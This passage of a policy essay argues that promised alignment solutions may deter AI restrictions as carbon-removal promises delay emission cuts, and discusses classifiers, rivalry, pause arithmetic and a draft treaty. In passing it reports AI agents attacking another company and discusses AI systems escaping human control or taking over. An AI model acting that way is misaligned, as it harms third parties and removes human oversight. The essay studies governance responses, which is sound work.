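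Technical progress has also made restriction easier. Anthropic's policy required it to stop people from using certain models to make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, the company developed classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It began using them in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. Some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers.

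A rule that requires such safeguards is much easier to defend once a company has shown that they work and that it can still do business. The policy also influenced the safeguards. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very like the policy, because the work needed busy people in many departments to cooperate. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort. This supports the earlier point that companies have a stronger incentive to develop safety measures when a rule demands them, although the evidence comes from the people who wrote the rule.

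Law has also followed company practice. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to have and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that companies' voluntary policies helped inform these measures. It has an interest in saying so, but the measures do closely resemble those policies.

A law that relies on a company's own plan can weaken when the company changes the plan. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to follow their safety frameworks, and that Anthropic was the first to rewrite its framework so that following it no longer meant keeping firm commitments. The participant also cited the European code, which allows a company to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

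Some rules became practical as safeguards improved, but others failed because progress was too slow. Anthropic kept the requirement it could meet with classifiers and dropped an unconditional commitment that might have required security against the most capable states. A legislature that wanted the stronger requirement would have to be willing to stop development until someone could meet it.

### How much rivalry explains

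Developers and governments cited rivalry more often than any promised solution. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he favoured tighter controls on the chips China can buy. He proposed three steps in September but committed Anthropic to taking only one of them alone, admitting evaluators, which adds scrutiny but does not in itself slow the company down.

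Commercial rivalry works in a similar way. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In January 2026 Amodei had written that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that this made it very hard for civilisation to restrain it at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this his bleakest passage. He also predicted that the race would make it harder for companies to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own (quoted in Lockwood), and he saw legislation as the only solution.

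In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that rivalry between states justifies removing rules only if a lead lasts, regulation substantially slows innovation, and developing advanced AI first without safeguards makes a country more secure. He disputes all three assumptions. For instance, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gave up safety rules for speed would not stay ahead for long.

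Abiri concludes that people keep making the rivalry argument because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If he is right, rivalry is partly an excuse and has less effect than its frequent mention suggests. The same doubt applies to any stated reason. But a company that cites rivals to avoid regulation may also be under real pressure from them, and Abiri's evidence does not distinguish the excuse from the pressure.

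Rivalry also doesn't explain the pauses of 2026 well. OpenAI's competitors were as strong in August, when it stopped training, as they had been in July. The difference was that its agents had attacked another company. One could object that a two-week pause gives rivals little advantage, and that a leading company can gain from an industry-wide slowdown because it keeps its lead. Alberto mentions cynics who read Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public. These objections don't explain why OpenAI also gave up a planned release.

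Rivalry is also an incomplete explanation because a race gives someone a reason to go ahead only if the danger seems bearable, as in Stafford and colleagues' model of two racing states. Vance seems to have found the danger bearable because he thought people exaggerated it. Amodei takes it very seriously but finds it bearable because he expects that careful developers can make AI safe. A public failure in alignment research would not affect Vance's reasons, but Amodei has said that he would have to stop if one occurred.

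## Where the climate comparison holds and where it fails

Amodei came close to saying that hope of a technical solution keeps his company from restricting itself more. Some parties in climate policy have been more open about such reasoning. WRI, an environmental research institute, reports that some oil and gas companies and some countries have indicated that they see carbon removal as a way to delay reducing their dependence on fossil fuels. In 2019 the American and Saudi delegations to the UN Environment Assembly objected to wording that ruled out geoengineering as a substitute for faster emission cuts.

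Steve Newman describes conditions that AI and climate change share in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written soon after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In both cases, many kinds of damage come through one channel, greenhouse gases for the climate and rising capability for AI. The first remedies people thought of, using far less energy or halting advanced models, were also very burdensome. New technology might lighten that burden, which gives people a reason to wait.

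The table compares the two cases. No study has measured these effects in AI, so the last column is a judgement.

| Feature | Climate | AI | Effect on deterrence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises the remedy | Removal firms, modellers, some oil companies | Mostly the developers a restriction would bind | Likelier |
| Measurement | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | No agreed unit of alignment | Less likely through formal trading, likelier through vague reassurance |
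| Agreed target | Temperature goals and carbon budgets | None | Likelier, and harder to prove |
| Timing of the remedy | Can follow the emissions | Must come before a system escapes control | More harmful |
| Reversibility | Partial, if removal works | None in the worst case | More harmful |
| Speed | Decades | Months or years | Shorter-lived, but harder to correct in time |
| Number of actors | Billions of emitters | A few developers and perhaps two dozen states | Easier to prevent, but more harmful where it occurs |
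| Benefits of the restricted activity | Mostly available from other sources | Perhaps available only from more capable AI | Likelier |

### Who makes the promise and how anyone checks it

Most companies that sell carbon removal don't sell oil, although oil companies buy captured carbon dioxide and have invested in removal. In AI, however, the developers who promise alignment are usually the ones a restriction would stop. They benefit when restrictions are delayed, and they hold most of the evidence about whether they are keeping their promise.

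People can overpromise without being dishonest. *Beyond ‘doing both’* points out that people have to promote a carbon removal technique to get it developed at all, which makes exaggeration "virtually unavoidable". An alignment team that competes for staff and chips is under similar pressure to exaggerate.

Newman mentions that for a long time few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted there was a climate problem, while many people who build AI say openly that it is dangerous. These admissions give legislators a reason to act that oil companies never gave them, but they may also make the AI industry's reassurances easier to believe.

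A government can subtract tonnes of captured carbon from an emissions target, but alignment has no unit that could be subtracted from a licensing rule, so the most explicit kind of substitution is less likely in AI. The lack of a unit also takes away a way to check claims of progress. An inspector can ask a country that claims to have removed a million tonnes of carbon to show where they are, but couldn't test a minister's claim that alignment research is going well.

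Partial measurements could mislead people too. Chen and colleagues reported that automated researchers had closed 82% of the gap on deception, meaning the gap on particular tests in small models. A legislator might take that to mean that researchers have solved 82% of the problem.

AI policy also has no agreed target. A country with a carbon budget can calculate how far it has fallen short, and McLaren's estimates of deterrence start from such a budget. Newman thinks any limit on AI, such as a maximum of a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), would be arbitrary. There is one real threshold, the point at which AI could escape human control, but nobody knows where it is. A government can therefore do nothing about AI without visibly missing a target.

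Targets can also cause problems. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, the 1.5 °C goal gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people came to think that passing it would bring sudden disaster. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. An arbitrary limit on AI could similarly lose support if developers passed it and nothing terrible happened.

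### A remedy that has to come first

In one respect, a broken promise to deliver a solution on time is much more harmful in AI than in climate policy. Carbon removal that arrives decades late, in 2060, can still lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, although it cannot undo the floods and heat waves of the intervening years. An alignment method that arrives after an uncontrollable system has taken over does no good, because nobody would be in a position to apply it.

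This applies only to the worst failures. OpenAI could still stop its training runs and add safeguards after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A remedy can come after the harm as long as people still control the system and the damage is limited.

Waiting can also make AI harder to restrict, whereas many emissions are easier for a government to cut now than in 1990 because clean energy has become much cheaper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, uses an estimate that software improvements reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years, inspectors who wanted to prevent the same capability would have to monitor chip clusters about 1/27 the size. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments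 have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive inspections.

One advantage of AI's faster pace is that its promises can be checked sooner. Most people who promise carbon removal for 2060 will have retired before anyone can check, whereas OpenAI's four-year alignment goal falls due in July 2027. A public failure could renew pressure for restriction, provided it comes before dangerous systems do and people can recognise it.

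### Few actors and large benefits

*Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts the billions of people and firms that emit carbon with the handful of leading AI developers and the "dozen or two states" that matter, and suggests that this may make AI the easier problem to solve. Campaigners and regulators can watch a few companies much more closely than billions of emitters. But one over-optimistic AI developer or government might cause all the others to abandon restraint, whereas a single country's over-optimism about climate changes global emissions only a little.

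An example from Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, shows how this could happen. Two countries can each rush to build superintelligence. Each expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%. A country whose rival is rushing therefore has a reason to rush too. If its rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may be more than winning is worth. Both countries can then hold back without a treaty, as long as each expects the other to.

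To extend the example, suppose a promised alignment method persuades one country that its own chance of causing extinction is only 15%. Rushing then seems to add just 5 percentage points of risk, and winning may look worth it. Once that country rushes, the other has a reason to follow. If the method doesn't work, both countries face a risk of 50% or more instead of 10%, because one government believed the promise.

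AI also offers more than fossil fuels do in return for the risk. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that nobody said fossil fuels would cure cancer, and that AI's benefits make restraint far harder to argue for. People can get most of what coal provides from other sources of electricity, but some of what they hope to get from advanced AI may have no other source. Promises that let them keep developing AI are therefore more attractive, and more likely to deter restrictions. AI's benefits also give a government a good reason to refuse restrictions even if it ignores every promise about safety, so researchers would find it harder to tell whether such promises caused a refusal.

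Newman expects AI safety measures to cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy system. That may be true of testing and research, but not of a long halt, where the main loss would be the benefits of AI that people would have to do without.

### McLaren's three types in AI

Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020) describes a precedent for *substitution and failure* that predates the current debate about carbon removal. For years, officials approved new coal power plants if they were "carbon capture and storage ready", meaning their owners could add the equipment later. The AI equivalent would be to let developers train a dangerous model because they have a plan to align it afterwards. This kind of substitution does not require a unit of alignment, because officials only have to accept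 the plan.

McLaren lists several ways in which removal could fail, and most of them have a counterpart in AI:

- The technique may never work. An alignment method may also fail completely on more capable models.
- It may work but capture less carbon than its developers expected, so that each tonne costs more and companies build less of it. A developer might similarly find an alignment method so expensive that it applies the method only to some models.
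- Stored carbon may leak. Further training could weaken an alignment method's effects, a possibility that Chen and colleagues did not test at length.
- Companies may turn captured carbon into fuel or plastic, which returns it to the air later. A developer could likewise use alignment research mainly to make a product more obedient and easier to sell.

A remedy's failure counts as deterrence only if the remedy replaced another measure. Research on protecting people from models that others have already downloaded, for example, doesn't replace a law on future training.

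*Rebounds* can exceed the size of the original promise. McLaren warns that a company with inaccurate data or the wrong incentives might keep running a technique that emits more carbon than it captures. Similarly, a developer could keep running an automated research programme that sped up capability research more than alignment research, if it published only the alignment results. Energy researchers can compare the carbon stored in an oil well with the carbon in the extra oil extracted, but nobody has a comparable accounting for alignment research.

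*Imagined offsets* change the most when applied to AI. When several parties count the same trees, as in McLaren's example, at most one of them can be right, because each tonne of carbon the trees absorb can offset only one tonne of emissions. But an alignment method is knowledge, so every developer can use it at once. A laboratory, a cloud-computing company and a regulator can all rely on the same future method without double-counting, provided it arrives in time and they all get it.

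If several parties rely on the same promised solution and it doesn't arrive, they all lose their protection together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory, a cloud company and a regulator could each take a precaution that independently halves the risk of a disaster, but each skips its precaution because it expects the solution to arrive. If the solution fails, each party may think it has doubled the risk, but together they have made it eight times as high.

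Secrecy could bring back something like double counting. If one company solves the alignment problem and keeps the method to itself, its rivals will have counted on a solution they can't use. Carlsmith notes that sharing safety research can reveal valuable secrets about how a model works, so companies and countries may hesitate to share it even when they want others to be safe.

McLaren's estimate also leaves out helpful side effects. For example, better machines for taking carbon from the air could make it cheaper to capture carbon at power stations. Anthropic's classifiers had a similar effect in AI because they showed that a rule requiring such classifiers was practical. Nobody has estimated these benefits for AI.

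### Whether a pause would slow alignment research

Cutting emissions does not hinder carbon removal. An engineer improving a capture machine does not need more coal plants to test it. Ending oil production quickly would eliminate some customers for captured carbon dioxide, but the research could continue with other funding.

Alignment researchers study the systems that a restriction would withhold. Someone might therefore oppose a pause because they expect an alignment solution and think the pause would prevent it. Their opposition would still count as mitigation deterrence, because expecting a solution leads them to support less restriction. But it would be harmless if they are right that the research needs those systems, and a government that ignored them could lose both the solution and the benefits of AI.

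The case for continuing has three parts. First, weak models may not have the faults that matter most. Amodei, for example, thought the models of 2023 could not deceive people to any significant degree. Second, more capable models make better researchers. Third, safety methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones, so researchers may need strong models to develop methods that work. Anthropic's earlier safety strategy, which made staying close to the frontier a top priority, follows from this view.

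Carlsmith argues that if people don't have enough time at each stage for the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe, they will fail, however good their methods are. He asks opponents of restraint what they would do if humanity could survive only by slowing down, and says that in those scenarios their plan amounts to dying.

But he accepts much of the case for access to capable models. He thinks a pause should mainly serve to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research by AI systems themselves. Human researchers are few and slow, so a pause might have to last a very long time if they did all the work. He also thinks restraint should apply again at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step once developers have shown that it is safe. He rejects the idea of a single pause in which researchers solve the problem before the race resumes.

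Invented numbers can illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Suppose making the next generation of models safe takes twelve months of research with present models, and the next generation would double the speed of research. If developers train that generation after six months, half the work remains. The new models could finish it in three months, whereas researchers using present models would need six. A pause therefore delays the solution by three months, but it avoids three months of relying on research by models that nobody has yet made safe.

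If half of the problem appears only in the next generation of models, researchers can't do that half of the work with present models, however long a pause lasts. Building a slightly stronger system under tight control would then make more sense than waiting.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues give each side some support. The agents found useful methods by training small open models, so at least some research doesn't need a frontier model as its subject. But the agents themselves were Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. A freeze that let people keep using existing models would have allowed that work to continue, while a ban some years earlier would have prevented it. The argument that research needs frontier models is therefore stronger against a pause in 2023 than against one now. It also remains strong for faults that no existing model is capable enough to have.

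Waiting can do harm even if research continues. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) analyzes delay by counting only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, those who die during a delay lose a great deal, and Bostrom concludes that a slowdown should last a few years at most. Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes is about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, he thinks another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects each year of research to achieve that easily for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

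A long pause would also be hard to maintain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% could do so in about four and a half. This progress might slow during a pause because fewer people would be working on AI, or automation might speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that an international pause of a few years may be feasible, and that those first years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

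### A treaty that waits for the solution

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty in 2025 that makes alignment the condition for ending a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly below what developers used for some widely available models of 2025. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could continue to use existing models.

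The draft leaves the exact conditions for lifting the ban to negotiation. It suggests a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project that would then proceed with caution. Until the agreed conditions are met, a developer can't get the ban relaxed by promising a solution. This reverses the usual order in mitigation deterrence, where the promise of a future technology delays emissions cuts before the technology has been shown to work.

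Scher and colleagues also respond to the argument that automated alignment research would make such a long halt unnecessary. They accept that it might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. They argue that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They also reject relying on defensive technology, because they expect at least one new weapon or method of attack to be too hard to defend against.

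The treaty would not necessarily stop alignment research. Each training run in the experiments by Chen and colleagues took about half an hour on one chip. At roughly 10^15 operations a second, that is about 2 × 10^18 operations, thousands of times below the level at which monitoring starts, if inspectors count only the additional training. The restrictions on research could cause more trouble. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved methods. A new way of making models more reliable may also make them more capable, so someone would have to decide whether it counted as alignment or as forbidden progress.

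Deciding when to lift the ban is also a problem. Researchers can spend years solving alignment problems in existing models, but they can't show that their methods work on superintelligence while the treaty prevents anyone from building it. Without that evidence, a council might lift the ban too early out of optimism or never lift it out of caution. Carlsmith warns against requirements such as a formal proof of safety, because the decision should also weigh the downsides of waiting another year.

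Carlsmith also identifies a political difficulty. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's evidence without passing its secrets to competitors. An international inspector might pass American secrets to China, or Chinese secrets to the United States, and a secret project could then use them. Governments might prefer a treaty with no procedure for approving new models because they would have to share less, but Carlsmith thinks such a treaty is less likely to win support.

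If he is right, the prospect of alignment can make restriction easier to accept, because a government may agree to a halt if it expects a solution to end it. The same expectation could later weaken the treaty if governments think the solution is close and start to relax the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

### Technology that makes policy possible

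Newman is more hopeful about technical progress, arguing that it makes new policies possible. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when he wrote, and voters would not have accepted a law requiring clean technology at that price. As the technology became cheaper and better, governments could require electric cars, heat pumps and renewable energy. Newman suggests watermarks on AI-generated content as a similar early step. If engineers had a reliable way to add them, lawmakers could make them compulsory.

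Both examples describe technology that works. Legislators can require a reliable watermark once it exists, but if a company expects to finish one in three years, they have a reason to wait until then. Newman's view is compatible with mitigation deterrence because the promise of a technology can delay a rule that the finished technology later makes possible.

Newman himself says that climate progress came through subsidies, efficiency standards, research grants and other government measures, so policy helped to produce the cheap solar technology that made stronger policy possible. A government that followed this precedent in AI would pass some rules before the solution was ready. People also kept burning coal for decades while solar panels became cheaper. Newman acknowledges that AI will probably move faster than climate change, and that regulation will have to slow AI down if safety work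 can't keep up.

He also doubts that AI will repeat the most helpful part of the climate story, which is that clean energy can now win customers on price alone, even those who don't care about the climate. He thinks safe AI is unlikely ever to be more profitable than unsafe AI, and suggests that nuclear nonproliferation may be a better model in this respect. A technical advance might therefore make a rule practical without giving developers enough reason to follow it voluntarily.

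Newman thinks the history of climate policy counts against the objection that small successes relieve the pressure for larger changes. But we can't tell from that history whether governments would have done more without the small successes, because there is no comparison case.

### Safeguards that carry over

The safeguard climate writers recommend most often is separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal. If a country must cut its emissions by 80 tonnes and remove another 20, it can't make up for missing the first target by promising to exceed the second. WRI recommends this for countries' long-term strategies. *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* (Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce, 2023) also proposes separate targets for intermediate years.

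Governments have not always taken this advice. The European Parliament's *EU climate law* describes a binding target to cut net emissions, counting removals, by 90% from their 1990 level by 2040. From 2036, up to five percentage points can come from international credits, so the Union's own net emissions may fall by only 85%. The law also lets permanent removals within the Union offset hard-to-eliminate emissions in its carbon market. The target took effect on 7 April 2026, according to Carbon Gap's *2040 target*. Climate Action Tracker's *RESPONSE* calls for a cut of at least 95% and separate targets for removal by land and by technology. If legislators still combine cuts and removals when both can be measured in tonnes, AI policymakers may find it even harder to keep restrictions and promised safeguards separate.

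The nearest equivalent in AI would be a rule that counts only safeguards developers have already demonstrated. To train a model above some level of danger, a developer would have to show outside evaluators that its safeguards work on its most capable existing systems, and give good reasons to expect them to work on the next one. Its research budget, its plans and any forecast that alignment will be ready in time would not count. Carlsmith favours a similar rule, under which companies would submit safety arguments at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and could not legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified them.

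Other climate safeguards can be adapted in the same way, though these adaptations are inferences that the climate writers do not draw:

- *Like for like.* Höglund and colleagues would let only permanent storage compensate for fossil emissions, because a forest can burn. In AI, a developer that releases a model for anyone to download, which it cannot undo, would need safeguards that users cannot remove.
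- *Cautious assumptions.* Höglund and colleagues advise governments to assume that little removal will be available. An AI regulator could plan as if alignment will come late, then relax the rule if it comes early.
- *Detailed plans.* They would also ask anyone who relies on future removal for a roadmap that shows how it is feasible. A developer that cites a future alignment solution could have to say when it is due, how outsiders will test it and what the company will stop doing if it fails.
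- *Plain statements of size.* *Beyond ‘doing both’* criticises the common claim that the world needs both removal and emission cuts, because the claim gives no idea of how much each should contribute. A statement that AI needs both safety research and regulation is just as empty unless it says which rules should apply before the research succeeds.

A rule based on demonstrated safeguards still depends on how good the demonstration is. Tests on one generation of models may be poor evidence about the next, and evaluators could make the same mistakes as the developer. The rule would become a permanent ban if evaluators demanded complete certainty. But if they accepted any plausible argument, developers could go ahead on the promise of future safeguards, much as a coal plant might be approved because carbon capture could be added later.

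These safeguards also protect only restrictions that already exist. In AI, the promise of a solution may have most of its effect earlier, by persuading legislators not to pass a restriction at all. Legislators could address this by passing a restriction now that takes effect on a fixed date unless developers have demonstrated an adequate solution by then. Those who trust the promise would have less reason to object, since they would expect the restriction never to apply. If the solution was late, legislators could still postpone the restriction, but they would have to vote to do so and give their reasons.
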